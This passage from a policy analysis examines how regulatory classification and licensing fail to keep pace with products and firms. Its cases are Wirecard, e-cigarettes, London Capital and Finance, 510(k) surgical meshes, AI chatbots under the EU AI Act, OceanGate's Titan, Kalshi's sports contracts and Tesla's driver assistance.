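Wirecard combined a bank with a technology business. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, supervised the subsidiary Wirecard Bank but classed the parent, Wirecard AG, as a technology company. Classing the parent as a financial holding company would have brought the wider group under banking supervision. Much of the payments business therefore remained outside that supervision. After the collapse, BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, told members of parliament that the Bundesbank and the European Central Bank had shared BaFin's view of the parent. His account spread responsibility across the three institutions, although the bank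 was small enough for BaFin to supervise directly. BaFin also said that the district government of Lower Bavaria was responsible for checking the parent's controls against money laundering, which the Bavarian authorities denied.

Other officials had the job of checking the company's accounts. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body with a public mandate, examined listed companies' accounts first. BaFin could ask it to open an examination, take one over in some circumstances, and impose measures. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, reviewed how this system had performed. Its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) concluded that BaFin and FREP were "not aligned" in how they saw each other's role when a company's accounts might be fraudulent.

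The details of the Wirecard case come close to the model. Newspapers and analysts had published allegations against the company since 2015. Between 2016 and 2018, FREP nevertheless did not select Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination, and BaFin did not ask it to. BaFin could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. It had trouble forming such doubts because it requested and received too little precise information, and because confidentiality rules sometimes hindered it. Both bodies had a legal duty to notify prosecutors if they suspected a crime, but both thought the threshold for doing so was high, and ESMA doubted that they had the powers to gather the evidence needed to meet it.

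A lack of resources does not explain this. ESMA judged that both bodies had enough staff with the right skills and had assigned adequate resources to Wirecard.

In other respects the model fits badly. The law set an order between the two bodies, so the confusion was more about what each should do if it found signs of a crime than about which came first. BaFin also took action itself. After the Financial Times published a detailed report in January 2019, BaFin asked FREP to investigate the accounts, but it also barred investors for two months from increasing their net bets against Wirecard's shares, and filed a criminal complaint against several short sellers (investors who profit when a price falls) and the journalist who wrote the report. An agency that wanted to leave the company to somebody else would hardly have done that. BaFin seems to have taken the possibility of an attack on the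 company very seriously, and its failure looks more like misjudgement than avoidance.

Some of the failures occurred inside BaFin. ESMA found that the team enforcing reporting rules was unaware of relevant press articles, even ones followed by sharp falls in the share price, and did not receive some complaints in time. Merging two agencies may therefore just replace a gap between agencies with a gap between teams.

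Wirecard was also a fraud, and the people running it were trying to mislead anyone who examined it. *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?*, a 2020 study for the European Parliament by Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues, lists five lines of defence that failed: the company's internal controls, its supervisory board, its outside auditor, the bodies overseeing accounts and audits, and BaFin. Langenbucher was a member of BaFin's supervisory board. She and her colleagues point out that a supervisor hears from many informants at once, including disgruntled employees and market manipulators, and that it is often obvious only afterwards which one was right. The accounting firm KPMG, which Wirecard hired in October 2019 for a forensic investigation, reported in April 2020 that it could not verify €1 billion in foreign accounts. A regulator with clear responsibility for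 the whole group could have demanded answers earlier, but it would still have had to disbelieve the documents it received.

Langenbucher and colleagues mainly wanted BaFin to have stronger investigative powers and clear accountability, with FREP reduced to an optional helper. When the German parliament's committee of inquiry finished its work in June 2021, three opposition parties blamed a collective failure of supervision and politicians' desire for a national technology champion.

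### E-cigarettes

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. In the United States, the dispute over how to classify it concerned one agency with two sets of rules. The FDA at first treated e-cigarettes as drug-device combinations, which nobody could sell without its approval. Importers sued after the agency stopped shipments at the border.

The FDA's authority over tobacco was fairly new. As Gersen notes, the agency denied for many years that it had any. It reversed its position in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2000. Congress gave it specific powers over tobacco products in 2009.

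In *Sottera v. FDA* (December 2010), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the FDA could not regulate nicotine products derived from tobacco as drugs or devices unless the seller made therapeutic claims. Otherwise it had to use the 2009 tobacco law, which applied automatically only to cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. The FDA had to issue a rule to cover anything else. It announced plans for one in April 2011, published a draft in April 2014 and completed the rule in May 2016. Until the rule took effect that August, federal law did not prohibit shops from selling e-cigarettes to children, though many states did.

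The federal government's National Youth Tobacco Survey asks students whether they have used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days. The figures here are for high school students.

| Year | Share using e-cigarettes | Federal position |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | FDA announces that it will write a rule |
| 2012 | 2.8% | No rule |
| 2013 | 4.5% | No rule |
| 2014 | 13.4% | Draft rule |
| 2015 | 16.0% | Draft rule |
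| 2016 | 11.3% | Rule takes effect in August |
| 2017 | 11.7% | FDA postpones the deadline for product applications |
| 2018 | 20.8% | Rule in force, products on sale without authorisation |
| 2019 | 27.5% | A court orders an earlier deadline |
| 2020 | 19.6% | Applications due in September |

The first steep rise in use came while the FDA had no rule in force, and use roughly tripled between 2013 and 2014 alone. But the two agencies were not waiting for each other. The FDA had moved early, under the strictest regime available to it, and a court stopped it. From April 2011 everyone knew which agency was responsible. In the model, an agency acts once it is known to be responsible, but the FDA took five more years to do so.

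The model is wrong here because it reduces intervention to a single step. Writing a federal rule takes years of drafting, public comment and review, and the agency may then face another lawsuit. The benefit was also uncertain at first. Few teenagers used e-cigarettes in 2011, and some researchers hoped the devices would help adult smokers quit, so heavy regulation might have done harm. By 2014 the survey had provided much stronger evidence of the risk to teenagers.

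The highest figures in the table date from 2018 and 2019, after the FDA got its powers. The 2016 rule required manufacturers to apply for authorisation, but the FDA let existing products stay on the market in the meantime, and in 2017 it put off the deadline for e-cigarette applications until 2022. Health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge ordered the FDA to bring the date forward. The deadline for e-cigarettes already on sale when the rule took effect came in September 2020, almost ten years after *Sottera*.

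## Why do licences fail to follow a product as it changes?

Football Index launched with a main feature that its regulator had not assessed, and its operator, BetIndex, later added another without reporting it. This is licensing inertia, the tendency for a licence or classification to stay in force without review after the product has changed. It can happen even when everyone agrees which regulator is responsible.

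### How a licence goes out of date

A licensing regulator usually examines a firm most closely before the firm starts trading. It checks the application against the legal conditions and decides whether to approve the product described there. The licence then normally continues until someone gives the regulator a reason to reopen it, and the regulator relies on the firm to report changes. The firm has to judge which changes are worth reporting, and it has a motive to treat them as minor. Even an honest firm can get this wrong, because a product may become something different through dozens of small updates, none of which seems worth reporting on its own.

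Regulators could look for unreported changes themselves, but most oversee too many firms to check them all, so they concentrate on the large ones. Sheehan's criticism of the Gambling Commission applies here too, because a new kind of product usually starts small and so gets little attention.

By the time the firm is big enough to attract attention, stopping it is expensive, as the Commission found with Football Index. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product gains 1,000 users a month and that closing it would cost each existing user £100. If the product is harmful, everyone who joins over the next year will lose £400, or £4.8 million in total. After three months, closure would cost users £300,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the product is harmful is more than about 6 per cent. After three years, closure would cost £3.6 million, and that chance has to be more than 75 per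 cent. The threshold is lower if a harmful product is bound to collapse anyway, because its existing users will then lose their £100 whatever the regulator does, but regulators seldom know in advance that it will collapse.

### London Capital and Finance

London Capital and Finance (LCF) was a British company that sold bonds to the public, ostensibly to fund loans to businesses. It had raised more than £237 million from 11,625 people by December 2018, when the FCA intervened. The Treasury ordered an investigation into the FCA's role, led by Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former appeal judge. Her report, *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation* (Gloster, 2020), is the fullest account of the case.

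A company generally needs no permission from the FCA to issue its own bonds, and an FCA lawyer confirmed in February 2016 that this applied to LCF. The FCA came to supervise LCF because the company held a consumer credit licence from the Office of Fair Trading, whose credit work passed to the FCA in April 2014. The FCA had about 25,000 authorised firms at the time and took on more than 50,000 others. It authorised LCF as a credit broker in May 2016 and added permission for corporate finance work in June 2017. LCF does not appear to have done any of the work these permissions covered. In its October 2016 business plan, LCF reported £0 in revenue from regulated business for 2015 and 2016.

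The permissions still helped LCF because they reassured buyers. FCA staff called this the "halo" effect, and a paper for the executives of the FCA's predecessor had described the risk in 2012. More than 1,000 people, mostly bondholders, wrote to Gloster's team, and a substantial proportion of the bondholders said they would not have invested in a firm that the FCA did not regulate. They had lost money and many wanted compensation, so they may have overstated how much the FCA's name mattered to them. But LCF evidently thought the name helped sales, since it put the words "authorised and regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority" at the top of its home page.

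In November 2017, the tax authority also approved LCF as a manager of ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, and sales rose significantly. LCF's bonds did not meet the legal requirements for the type of ISA it was advertising, but neither the FCA nor the tax authority checked. Gloster found that this was because of a gap in how the two divided responsibility for ISAs.

The FCA put LCF in a large group of mostly smaller firms that it did not supervise individually unless something went wrong. Staff tended to set aside warnings about the bonds. One person called the FCA at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018. In the first call, they asked why a company that had lent out millions had only £8 in the bank, and suggested that it might be a pyramid scheme. The call centre passed on concerns about LCF's website but left out the possible pyramid scheme. FCA staff sometimes told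 other callers that LCF's bonds were reputable, purely because the firm was authorised. After a caller made serious allegations in July 2018, a supervisor noted that they "relate to firm's unregulated activities" and were within the FCA's risk tolerance.

The FCA's advertising team did act, but it looked only at the wording. In January 2016 it objected to the phrase "Protection 100%" on LCF's website. LCF changed the phrase to "Assets secured" and made a risk warning more prominent, and the team closed its file. The team raised further concerns in 2016 and 2017, but nobody asked whether the repeated breaches pointed to a problem with the business.

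The law allowed the FCA to consider the bonds. To stay authorised, a firm must conduct all its affairs soundly and with regard to consumers' interests, and internal papers show that senior FCA staff knew they could act on unregulated business. Gloster accepted that the FCA had limited resources and had to set priorities, but she did not think this excused its failures over LCF.

Unlike BetIndex, LCF told its regulator, the FCA, a good deal about how it was actually making money. In September 2018 it applied for permission to advise ordinary investors, and it mentioned in its business plan that its bonds were bringing in £10 million to £15 million a month for "unregulated business". The official handling the application reasonably asked how LCF would assess whether its advice suited clients, but raised no concern about the existing business. At that rate LCF would have taken another £30 million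 to £45 million in the three months before the FCA's unannounced visit on 10 December. Even then, the FCA visited because a member of its intelligence team had noticed LCF's name in a report on another firm. A duty to report changes would not have helped much here, since the FCA already had the information and did not use it.

LCF went into administration in January 2019, and in early 2020 the administrators estimated that bondholders might recover as little as 25 per cent of their money from its assets. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO charges eight over London Capital & Finance collapse* (2026) puts the loss at £251 million across more than 11,200 investors. The office charged eight people on 16 November 2026, most of them with conspiracy to defraud, and their first court hearing is due on 7 December. Britain's financial compensation scheme had paid £57 million to 2,800 bondholders before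 the government stepped in, according to Which?'s *Government to pay £120m to London Capital & Finance investors*. A separate government scheme paid another £115 million, according to HM Treasury's *London Capital & Finance (LCF) compensation scheme*. If the fraud charges are proved, LCF will be weaker evidence about honest firms whose products gradually change, but the FCA could just as easily overlook an honest firm's product in the same way.

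### Medical devices cleared by similarity

A regulator that reviews every new version of a product can still approve a large change in small steps. In the United States, many medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) process. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate, and seldom needs a clinical trial. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, and so may its own predicate. These chains lead back to devices sold before 1976, when makers did not yet have to prove that a device was safe or effective.

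One such chain began with Mersilene, a polyester mesh that surgeons implant to support weak tissue when repairing hernias. It was on sale before 1976. The maker of the ProteGen sling, a pelvic implant, used Mersilene as the predicate although nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*. Makers of later pelvic meshes then cited ProteGen. Each device resembled the one before it, but the chain led from a hernia product to implants for a different part of the body without a trial there.

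*Trans vaginal mesh. Part 1* (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2023) describes a 1999 study of 34 women with the ProteGen implant, in which half of the meshes had eroded through the vaginal wall. The sample is too small to give a reliable failure rate, but the manufacturer, Boston Scientific, recalled 20,000 devices. The FDA still kept clearing meshes that cited ProteGen as their predicate.

In pelvic organ prolapse, organs such as the bladder drop out of position. Surgeons have treated it with mesh implanted through the vagina. In January 2016 the FDA moved this mesh into its highest risk class, which requires the most stringent review. In April 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling the mesh, according to the FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh Implants*.

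To find out how common such chains are, *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical new mesh cited a single predicate, which had been on the market for about four and a half years. But that predicate rested on a median of 33 earlier devices, spread over about seven generations. Together, the 77 meshes rested on 400 earlier devices, and 97 per cent of these descended from six meshes sold before 1976, including Mersilene, which had 183 descendants.

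Small differences add up over successive generations of a device. Suppose each new device shares 95 per cent of its predecessor's relevant properties, and each change affects a different part of the design. After seven generations, the latest device shares only about 70 per cent (0.95⁷) of those properties with the original. A reviewer who compares each device only with its predecessor will find a 95 per cent match every time.

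A design flaw can also pass down the chain. Zargar and Carr found three meshes that had been on sale for three to five years before their makers recalled them over flaws in design or materials. By then other manufacturers had begun to use them as predicates. Of the 74 recent meshes with a traceable ancestry, 12 descended from at least one of the three. A descendant may have dropped the faulty feature, so this does not prove that any of the 12 inherited the flaw. But the 510(k) paperwork lists only a device's immediate predicates, and the recalled mesh was on average three generations back, so a reviewer could easily have missed the connection.

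The same process cleared hip implants in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. More than 500,000 American patients received one (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, 2012). These implants failed more often than those made of other materials, and nearly 50 per cent of one type had failed after six years. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traced one problematic model back to 95 devices or device parts.

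### AI products that change after launch

AI products change faster than implants or bonds, and often keep the same name. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it was a chatbot that replied in text and could not look anything up. OpenAI has since added web search, a memory of earlier conversations, the ability to buy goods and an agent mode that operates websites for the user. Each addition can bring in a different body of law. Search led to ChatGPT being designated a search engine under EU law, memory raises data protection questions, and purchases involve consumer and payments law.

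Licensing inertia works differently for a general chatbot, which usually has no licence. Regulators, customers and the developer classify it as a general writing and question-answering tool, and that classification goes out of date as the product changes. A bank or hospital may have approved it on that basis. The Gambling Commission had BetIndex's application to compare with the later product, but no regulator examined the chatbot at launch, so none has an earlier description on file to compare with the current version.

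The developer can also change the underlying model without adding any visible feature. A new model might give much more confident medical answers while the screen looks the same. A surgeon has to choose to implant a new mesh, but an update to an online service can reach every user within days. Software has the advantage that a developer can usually withdraw a bad update, though this becomes harder once people have stored years of conversations in the product or built their work around it.

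### Rules for changes after approval

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main safety requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider has to assess whether a system meets these requirements before putting it on the market, and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. For example, if an employer's screening tool begins to rank existing staff for dismissal, its purpose has changed and the old assessment no longer covers it.

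This is a better test than similarity to the previous version because it compares the product with what someone assessed. Small changes should therefore eventually add up to a substantial one. But in most high-risk fields the provider does the assessment and is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial. The test is also little help with a general chatbot that nobody has classed as high-risk, since there is no original assessment to compare it with. If a company repurposes a general system for a high-risk use, the Act makes that company responsible as the provider. It is less clear what happens when users start relying on a chatbot for a high-risk use that no company intended.

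Under Article 111, systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Like the meshes sold before 1976, these systems can stay in use without meeting the newer standard. The rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Any postponement would allow more systems to qualify for the exemption.

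The Commission has a separate test for general-purpose models. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes, as a rule of thumb, the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This makes sense for retraining, which can change a model's capabilities. However, connecting a model to a web browser or a payment account takes almost no training, although it may change the risk to users far more.

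The FDA deals with this problem by approving some changes in advance. The maker of a cleared device must normally seek a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would be slow for AI software retrained every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI devices asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. For instance, the maker of software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the update only if it misses no more strokes than the previous version. An update that passes this test needs no further clearance.

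Congress also limited chains of predicates. A competitor that cites such a device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes made under the plan, so unreviewed updates cannot become the starting point for someone else's clearance. Products can still change in small steps from one clearance to the next, as mesh did.

A plan of this kind works best when the maker knows roughly what it will change and how to measure the result, as with retraining a stroke detector. It is poorly suited to adding memory or purchasing to a general assistant, because the developer may not know a year ahead which functions it will add, and no single test can show whether they are safe for every use people might make of them. The FDA also expects changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use, the purpose its maker gives for it, so a maker generally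 has to return to the FDA to add a new medical purpose. But a chatbot whose developer has never claimed a medical purpose may not be a medical device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

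## What happens when the firm's own description decides which rules apply?

The law often relies on a firm's own description of its product, as it does with a chatbot whose developer claims no medical purpose. The firm can then influence its product's category from the start, and it usually knows which category it prefers.

### Intended use, self-certification and self-classification

Whether a product is legally a medical device depends largely on its intended use. A company can generally sell a wrist sensor for tracking workouts without FDA review, but if it markets the same sensor for detecting an irregular heartbeat, the sensor becomes a medical device. The FDA can look beyond the company's stated purpose to its "objective intent", the term used in the agency's regulations, which it can infer from advertisements, the product's design, what sales staff say and how the company distributes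 the product. A disclaimer on the box therefore offers little protection if the advertisements promise a diagnosis.

The FDA has more trouble relying on how customers use a product. Under a 2021 amendment, it can't conclude that a company intends a new use for an approved or cleared product solely because the company knows doctors are using it that way. Sellers can also avoid the drug rules by making no therapeutic claims, as e-cigarette companies did after *Sottera*.

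Under self-certification, a firm formally declares that its product meets the rules and can then start selling it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. Futures exchanges once needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract, but since 2000 they can instead file a certification, explain why the contract complies, and open trading the next business day. The CFTC can halt a contract while it pursues a claim that the certification was false. It can also prohibit contracts on certain subjects, including "gaming", that it finds contrary to the public interest.

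Self-classification is less formal because the firm decides which legal category it belongs in and may not have to file anything. Tesla classified its own driving software, and Wirecard benefited in a similar way when BaFin accepted that Wirecard's parent company was a technology company.

Legislators have good reasons to rely on firms in these ways. The firm knows its product best, and an agency that tested everything would delay thousands of harmless products to catch a few bad ones. Most firms also have something to lose by lying. Suppose a false description saves a firm $2 million but costs it $10 million if an agency finds out. Lying then pays only if the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent, so the agency can deter it with occasional checks or larger penalties. But these measures don't help when a firm's description is true and happens to put its product in a lenient category.

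### OceanGate's "mission specialists"

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. OceanGate, its American operator, called its paying customers "mission specialists". The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) traces how the company came to use that term and which rules it was trying to avoid.

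A submersible that carries even one passenger for hire needs a Coast Guard certificate. To get one, the operator has to satisfy inspectors about construction, stability, firefighting and lifesaving equipment. The Titanic lies about 12,600 feet down, but Coast Guard policy limits certified passenger submersibles to 150 feet, roughly the deepest that emergency scuba divers can reach.

Research submersibles can avoid most of this. A local Coast Guard officer can designate one as an oceanographic research vessel by letter. The designation exempts it from inspection and most passenger rules and sets no depth limit. The vessel may then carry "scientific personnel", who must be aboard solely to do research or to teach or study subjects such as oceanography.

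OceanGate sought this designation for an earlier submersible, the Antipodes, and got different answers in different ports. Officers in Puget Sound and San Francisco issued letters in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 the Miami office first refused because OceanGate was charging passengers for pilot training, then agreed only if the passengers were students on accredited oceanography courses. OceanGate returned to San Francisco, where officials classed its plan to take two investors on a dive as carrying passengers for hire. The company's co-founder replied that the dives would support two non-profit organisations.

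By then OceanGate was calling its customers "citizen scientists" and charging them between $7,500 and $40,000. It later switched to "mission specialists", a term borrowed from the space industry, and began routing some payments through its charitable foundation. Under US law, paying for a place makes someone a passenger for hire, and the U.S. Coast Guard investigators concluded that the label made no difference. One customer on a 2020 dive, which cost participants $45,000, told the investigators that helping with the expedition was optional.

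OceanGate did not ask for the research designation for Titan. It also did not apply for a passenger certificate or register the vessel anywhere, although its lawyer told a federal court in 2021 that Titan was registered in the Bahamas. OceanGate had asked about registering there in 2019, but went no further after learning that Titan would have to meet recognised safety standards and satisfy a classification society, an independent body that assesses ships. It also avoided routine inspections by diving in international waters. The main safety treaty for passenger ships applies only to ships carrying more than 12 passengers, and the international guidelines for submersibles are voluntary. US law still applied to Titan because its owner was American.

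Several officials knew some of the facts. In 2017 a Coast Guard reservist who worked for OceanGate warned its chief executive, Stockton Rush, that the planned Titanic dives would be illegal. According to the reservist, Rush said he would register Titan in the Bahamas and stay in international waters, and that if the Coast Guard confronted him he would "buy a congressman".

In January 2018 OceanGate fired its director of marine operations, five days after he submitted a report listing 26 components that needed attention. He complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation claims from seafarers. An OSHA investigator emailed the Coast Guard about the case that February, but the message never reached the official concerned. OSHA had a backlog and did not begin investigating. OceanGate sued the former director in June, and he withdrew his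 complaint in December. The Coast Guard next heard of the case in August 2019, when it received a list of complaints that showed the case as settled. It took no action.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had OceanGate's plans for the Titanic dives, including the paying mission specialists, but its task was to protect the wreck. It accepted the company's description of the trips as "look but don't touch" and decided in 2021, 2022 and 2023 that they needed no permit. In July 2022 OceanGate's submersible Titan became entangled in the wreckage, and the company left this out of its account to the court overseeing the site. Because NOAA had not required a permit, it could not require the company to report the incident. Canada's fisheries department had written a letter of support because it hoped to use OceanGate's submersibles for research.

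OceanGate had some basis for calling its trips expeditions. Scientists and Titanic experts joined many of the dives, a laboratory analysed DNA from its water samples, and some customers helped with jobs such as bolting on the front dome. The company told customers in its waivers that Titan was experimental. Rush also complained that outside certification held back innovation, and the 150-foot limit did rule out a certified American passenger dive to the Titanic.

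The investigators accepted some of the criticism of the rules. The Coast Guard had not updated its main guidance on submersibles since 1993, and its manual wrongly classed submersibles with six or fewer paying passengers as exempt from inspection. In the announcement *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), Jason Neubauer, who chaired the investigation, called for "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts". But OceanGate's interest in science had faded after 2021, and it did not attach the water-sampling bottle to Titan for the last dive.

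### Sports contracts on prediction markets

Kalshi, the largest American prediction market, runs an exchange for contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. A customer who pays 60 cents for a contract on a team winning makes 40 cents if the team wins and loses the 60 cents if it doesn't. A bookmaker could offer the same bet, but would need a licence from each state. Kalshi has a federal licence as an exchange, and in January 2025 it certified its first sports contracts to the CFTC and began offering them nationwide.

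Kalshi's legal case depends on the word "swap". Federal law gives the CFTC exclusive authority over swaps on licensed exchanges, and the definition includes contracts whose payment depends on an event with a potential "financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A football result has commercial consequences for broadcasters and sponsors, so Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps and that state gambling law cannot apply to them. The states reply that almost any sports bet would then be a swap, and that Congress is unlikely to have removed their authority over sports betting without saying so.

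Kalshi also points out that its customers trade with one another at prices they set, and can sell before the event ends. Applying 50 states' gambling rules to a national exchange could make it unworkable. But Kalshi sometimes takes part in the trades itself, as the law professor Steve Vladeck notes in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026). Kalshi's argument in a 2024 case about election contracts is also awkward for it now, because it told the court that contracts on games such as the Super Bowl were what Congress had in mind when it let the CFTC ban "gaming".

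By November 2026 three federal appeals courts had ruled in disputes between Kalshi and the states, two of them for the states. The Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey. Another court sided with Nevada, finding that trading sports contracts on Kalshi was gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win*. In September the Sixth Circuit ruled unanimously that the contracts were not swaps and that federal commodities law would not protect them from gambling law in Ohio and Tennessee (Tupikova, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*). Kalshi has asked the full Sixth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*.

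The CFTC has taken Kalshi's side. In October it sued to stop Utah from enforcing its gambling laws against the company, and a day later Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies. Utah had moved to drop the charges by late November (Gouker, 2026, *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*). On 4 December the CFTC completed rules that explicitly place sports contracts under federal jurisdiction (Yang, *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*).

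Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia want the Supreme Court to hear New Jersey's appeal (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Kalshi asked the court on 7 December to wait, arguing that the new CFTC rules change the case (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does*). New Jersey's attorney general opposes any delay and says Kalshi "has no right to offer their sports bets without following state law" (Horney, 2026, *Kalshi Opposes SCOTUS Review of Prediction Markets, for Now*).

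The new rules may help Kalshi less than it hopes. An agency cannot expand its own jurisdiction by writing a rule, just as the SEC and the CFTC could not change theirs by agreement in the dispute over options. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, American courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

The market has grown quickly while the litigation continues. Trading on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket doubled between May and July 2026, mostly because of sports (Radde, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, 2026). In one week in September, prediction markets traded $19.46 billion, about 80 per cent of it on Kalshi (ReadWrite, *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B*, 2026). By comparison, trading on the year's American elections totalled $2.7 billion (Radde, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, 2026).

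The investment firm a16z crypto put October's prediction-market volume at a record $123.6 billion, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). The figure is notional, which normally means each contract is counted at its full payout. A contract that costs 10 cents and might pay $1 counts as $1, so customers had much less than $123.6 billion at stake.

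The CFTC claims authority over these contracts, so they have a regulator, but its rules may not deal with the dangers of gambling. Most states with legal sports betting set a minimum age of 21, while Kalshi has accepted customers from 18. In preliminary findings quoted by Gouker, New York City Council investigators reported disproportionate net losses among young users, and among individuals compared with institutions. They also reported deceptive marketing aimed at young people. The losses do not prove that state rules would have protected these customers, since people lose money with licensed bookmakers too.

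### Tesla's "driver assistance"

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving software into six levels, which many regulators use:

| Level | What the software does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises at all times |
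| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Does not have to take over in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Does not have to drive |

The levels of driving automation describe how the maker intends to divide the work between the software and the human, not how well the software drives. A car could go 10,000 miles without a mistake and remain at Level 2 if its maker still requires the driver to watch the road.

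In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls, but it does not approve new models before sale. States license drivers, register cars and write traffic laws. Software that takes over the driving is hard to fit into this scheme because it is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job.

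California wrote its own rules for autonomous vehicles, which apply from Level 3 upwards. A company testing one on public roads needed a permit, trained test drivers and $5 million in insurance or other financial cover. It also had to report collisions and each time a test driver took over for safety reasons. In late 2020, Tesla began letting some customers who had bought its Full Self-Driving (FSD) package use an unfinished version on city streets. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that the feature was Level 2 and that it expected the finished version to be Level 2 as well.

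Tesla's customers could therefore use the software without training as test drivers, and Tesla did not have to file the reports California required from companies testing autonomous cars. If the department had classed the same driving as a test of a Level 3 or Level 4 system, Tesla could not have released the software to hundreds of thousands of ordinary owners.

Tesla's classification was accurate in that the software made mistakes a driver had to correct, and Tesla told owners to stay attentive. Calling the software Level 3 would have been dangerous if the label had encouraged owners to look away. But Tesla had also said for years that it was building a car that would drive itself. If the levels depend on what the maker intends, these owners were arguably testing an early version of a Level 4 system. California's department said in early 2022 that it was reconsidering its position, but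 it did not bring the software under the testing rules.

The department instead challenged the product's name, accusing Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla replied that the department had known about the names for years without objecting. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had been deceptive. It later dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's sales licence after the company changed its marketing.

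The software, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is still Level 2 in 2026, and the driver remains responsible for the car. Some owners nevertheless use it for 95 per cent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that a Tesla had crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but this does not establish whether the software or the driver was at fault.

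The Level 2 label did not protect Tesla from federal action. NHTSA can pursue a safety defect in any vehicle, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the agency found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. This power is useful, but NHTSA normally uses it after a vehicle is on the road.

European regulators have more influence before a launch because carmakers need their approval. Tesla renamed the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The change was meant to help win approval, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Tesla did not change the software's name in the United States.

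### Which descriptions were false?

OceanGate's description of its customers as "mission specialists" was false under an existing legal test. The Coast Guard could have asked them whether they had paid, and the answer would have shown that they were passengers for hire. Its officers had questioned this arrangement in Miami and San Francisco years before Titan was built. The existing definition was enough, but the agency needed someone to put together what its own offices, OSHA and NOAA each knew.

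Closer checking would have done little to change Tesla's classification. An inspector who examined the software in 2020 would have found that it needed a human supervisor, as Tesla said. The classification was also convenient for Tesla, because it kept a large public trial of unfinished software outside rules written for a few hundred test cars. To cover that trial, California would have had to apply its rules based on what the software did on the road or how many people used it.

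Both sides of the Kalshi dispute know exactly what the contracts do but disagree about how the law classifies them, which only the courts or Congress can settle. Self-certification mattered mainly because it let Kalshi start before that was settled. By the time appeals courts ruled against the company, it had a large national business, and a ban would disrupt far more customers than it would have in January 2025.

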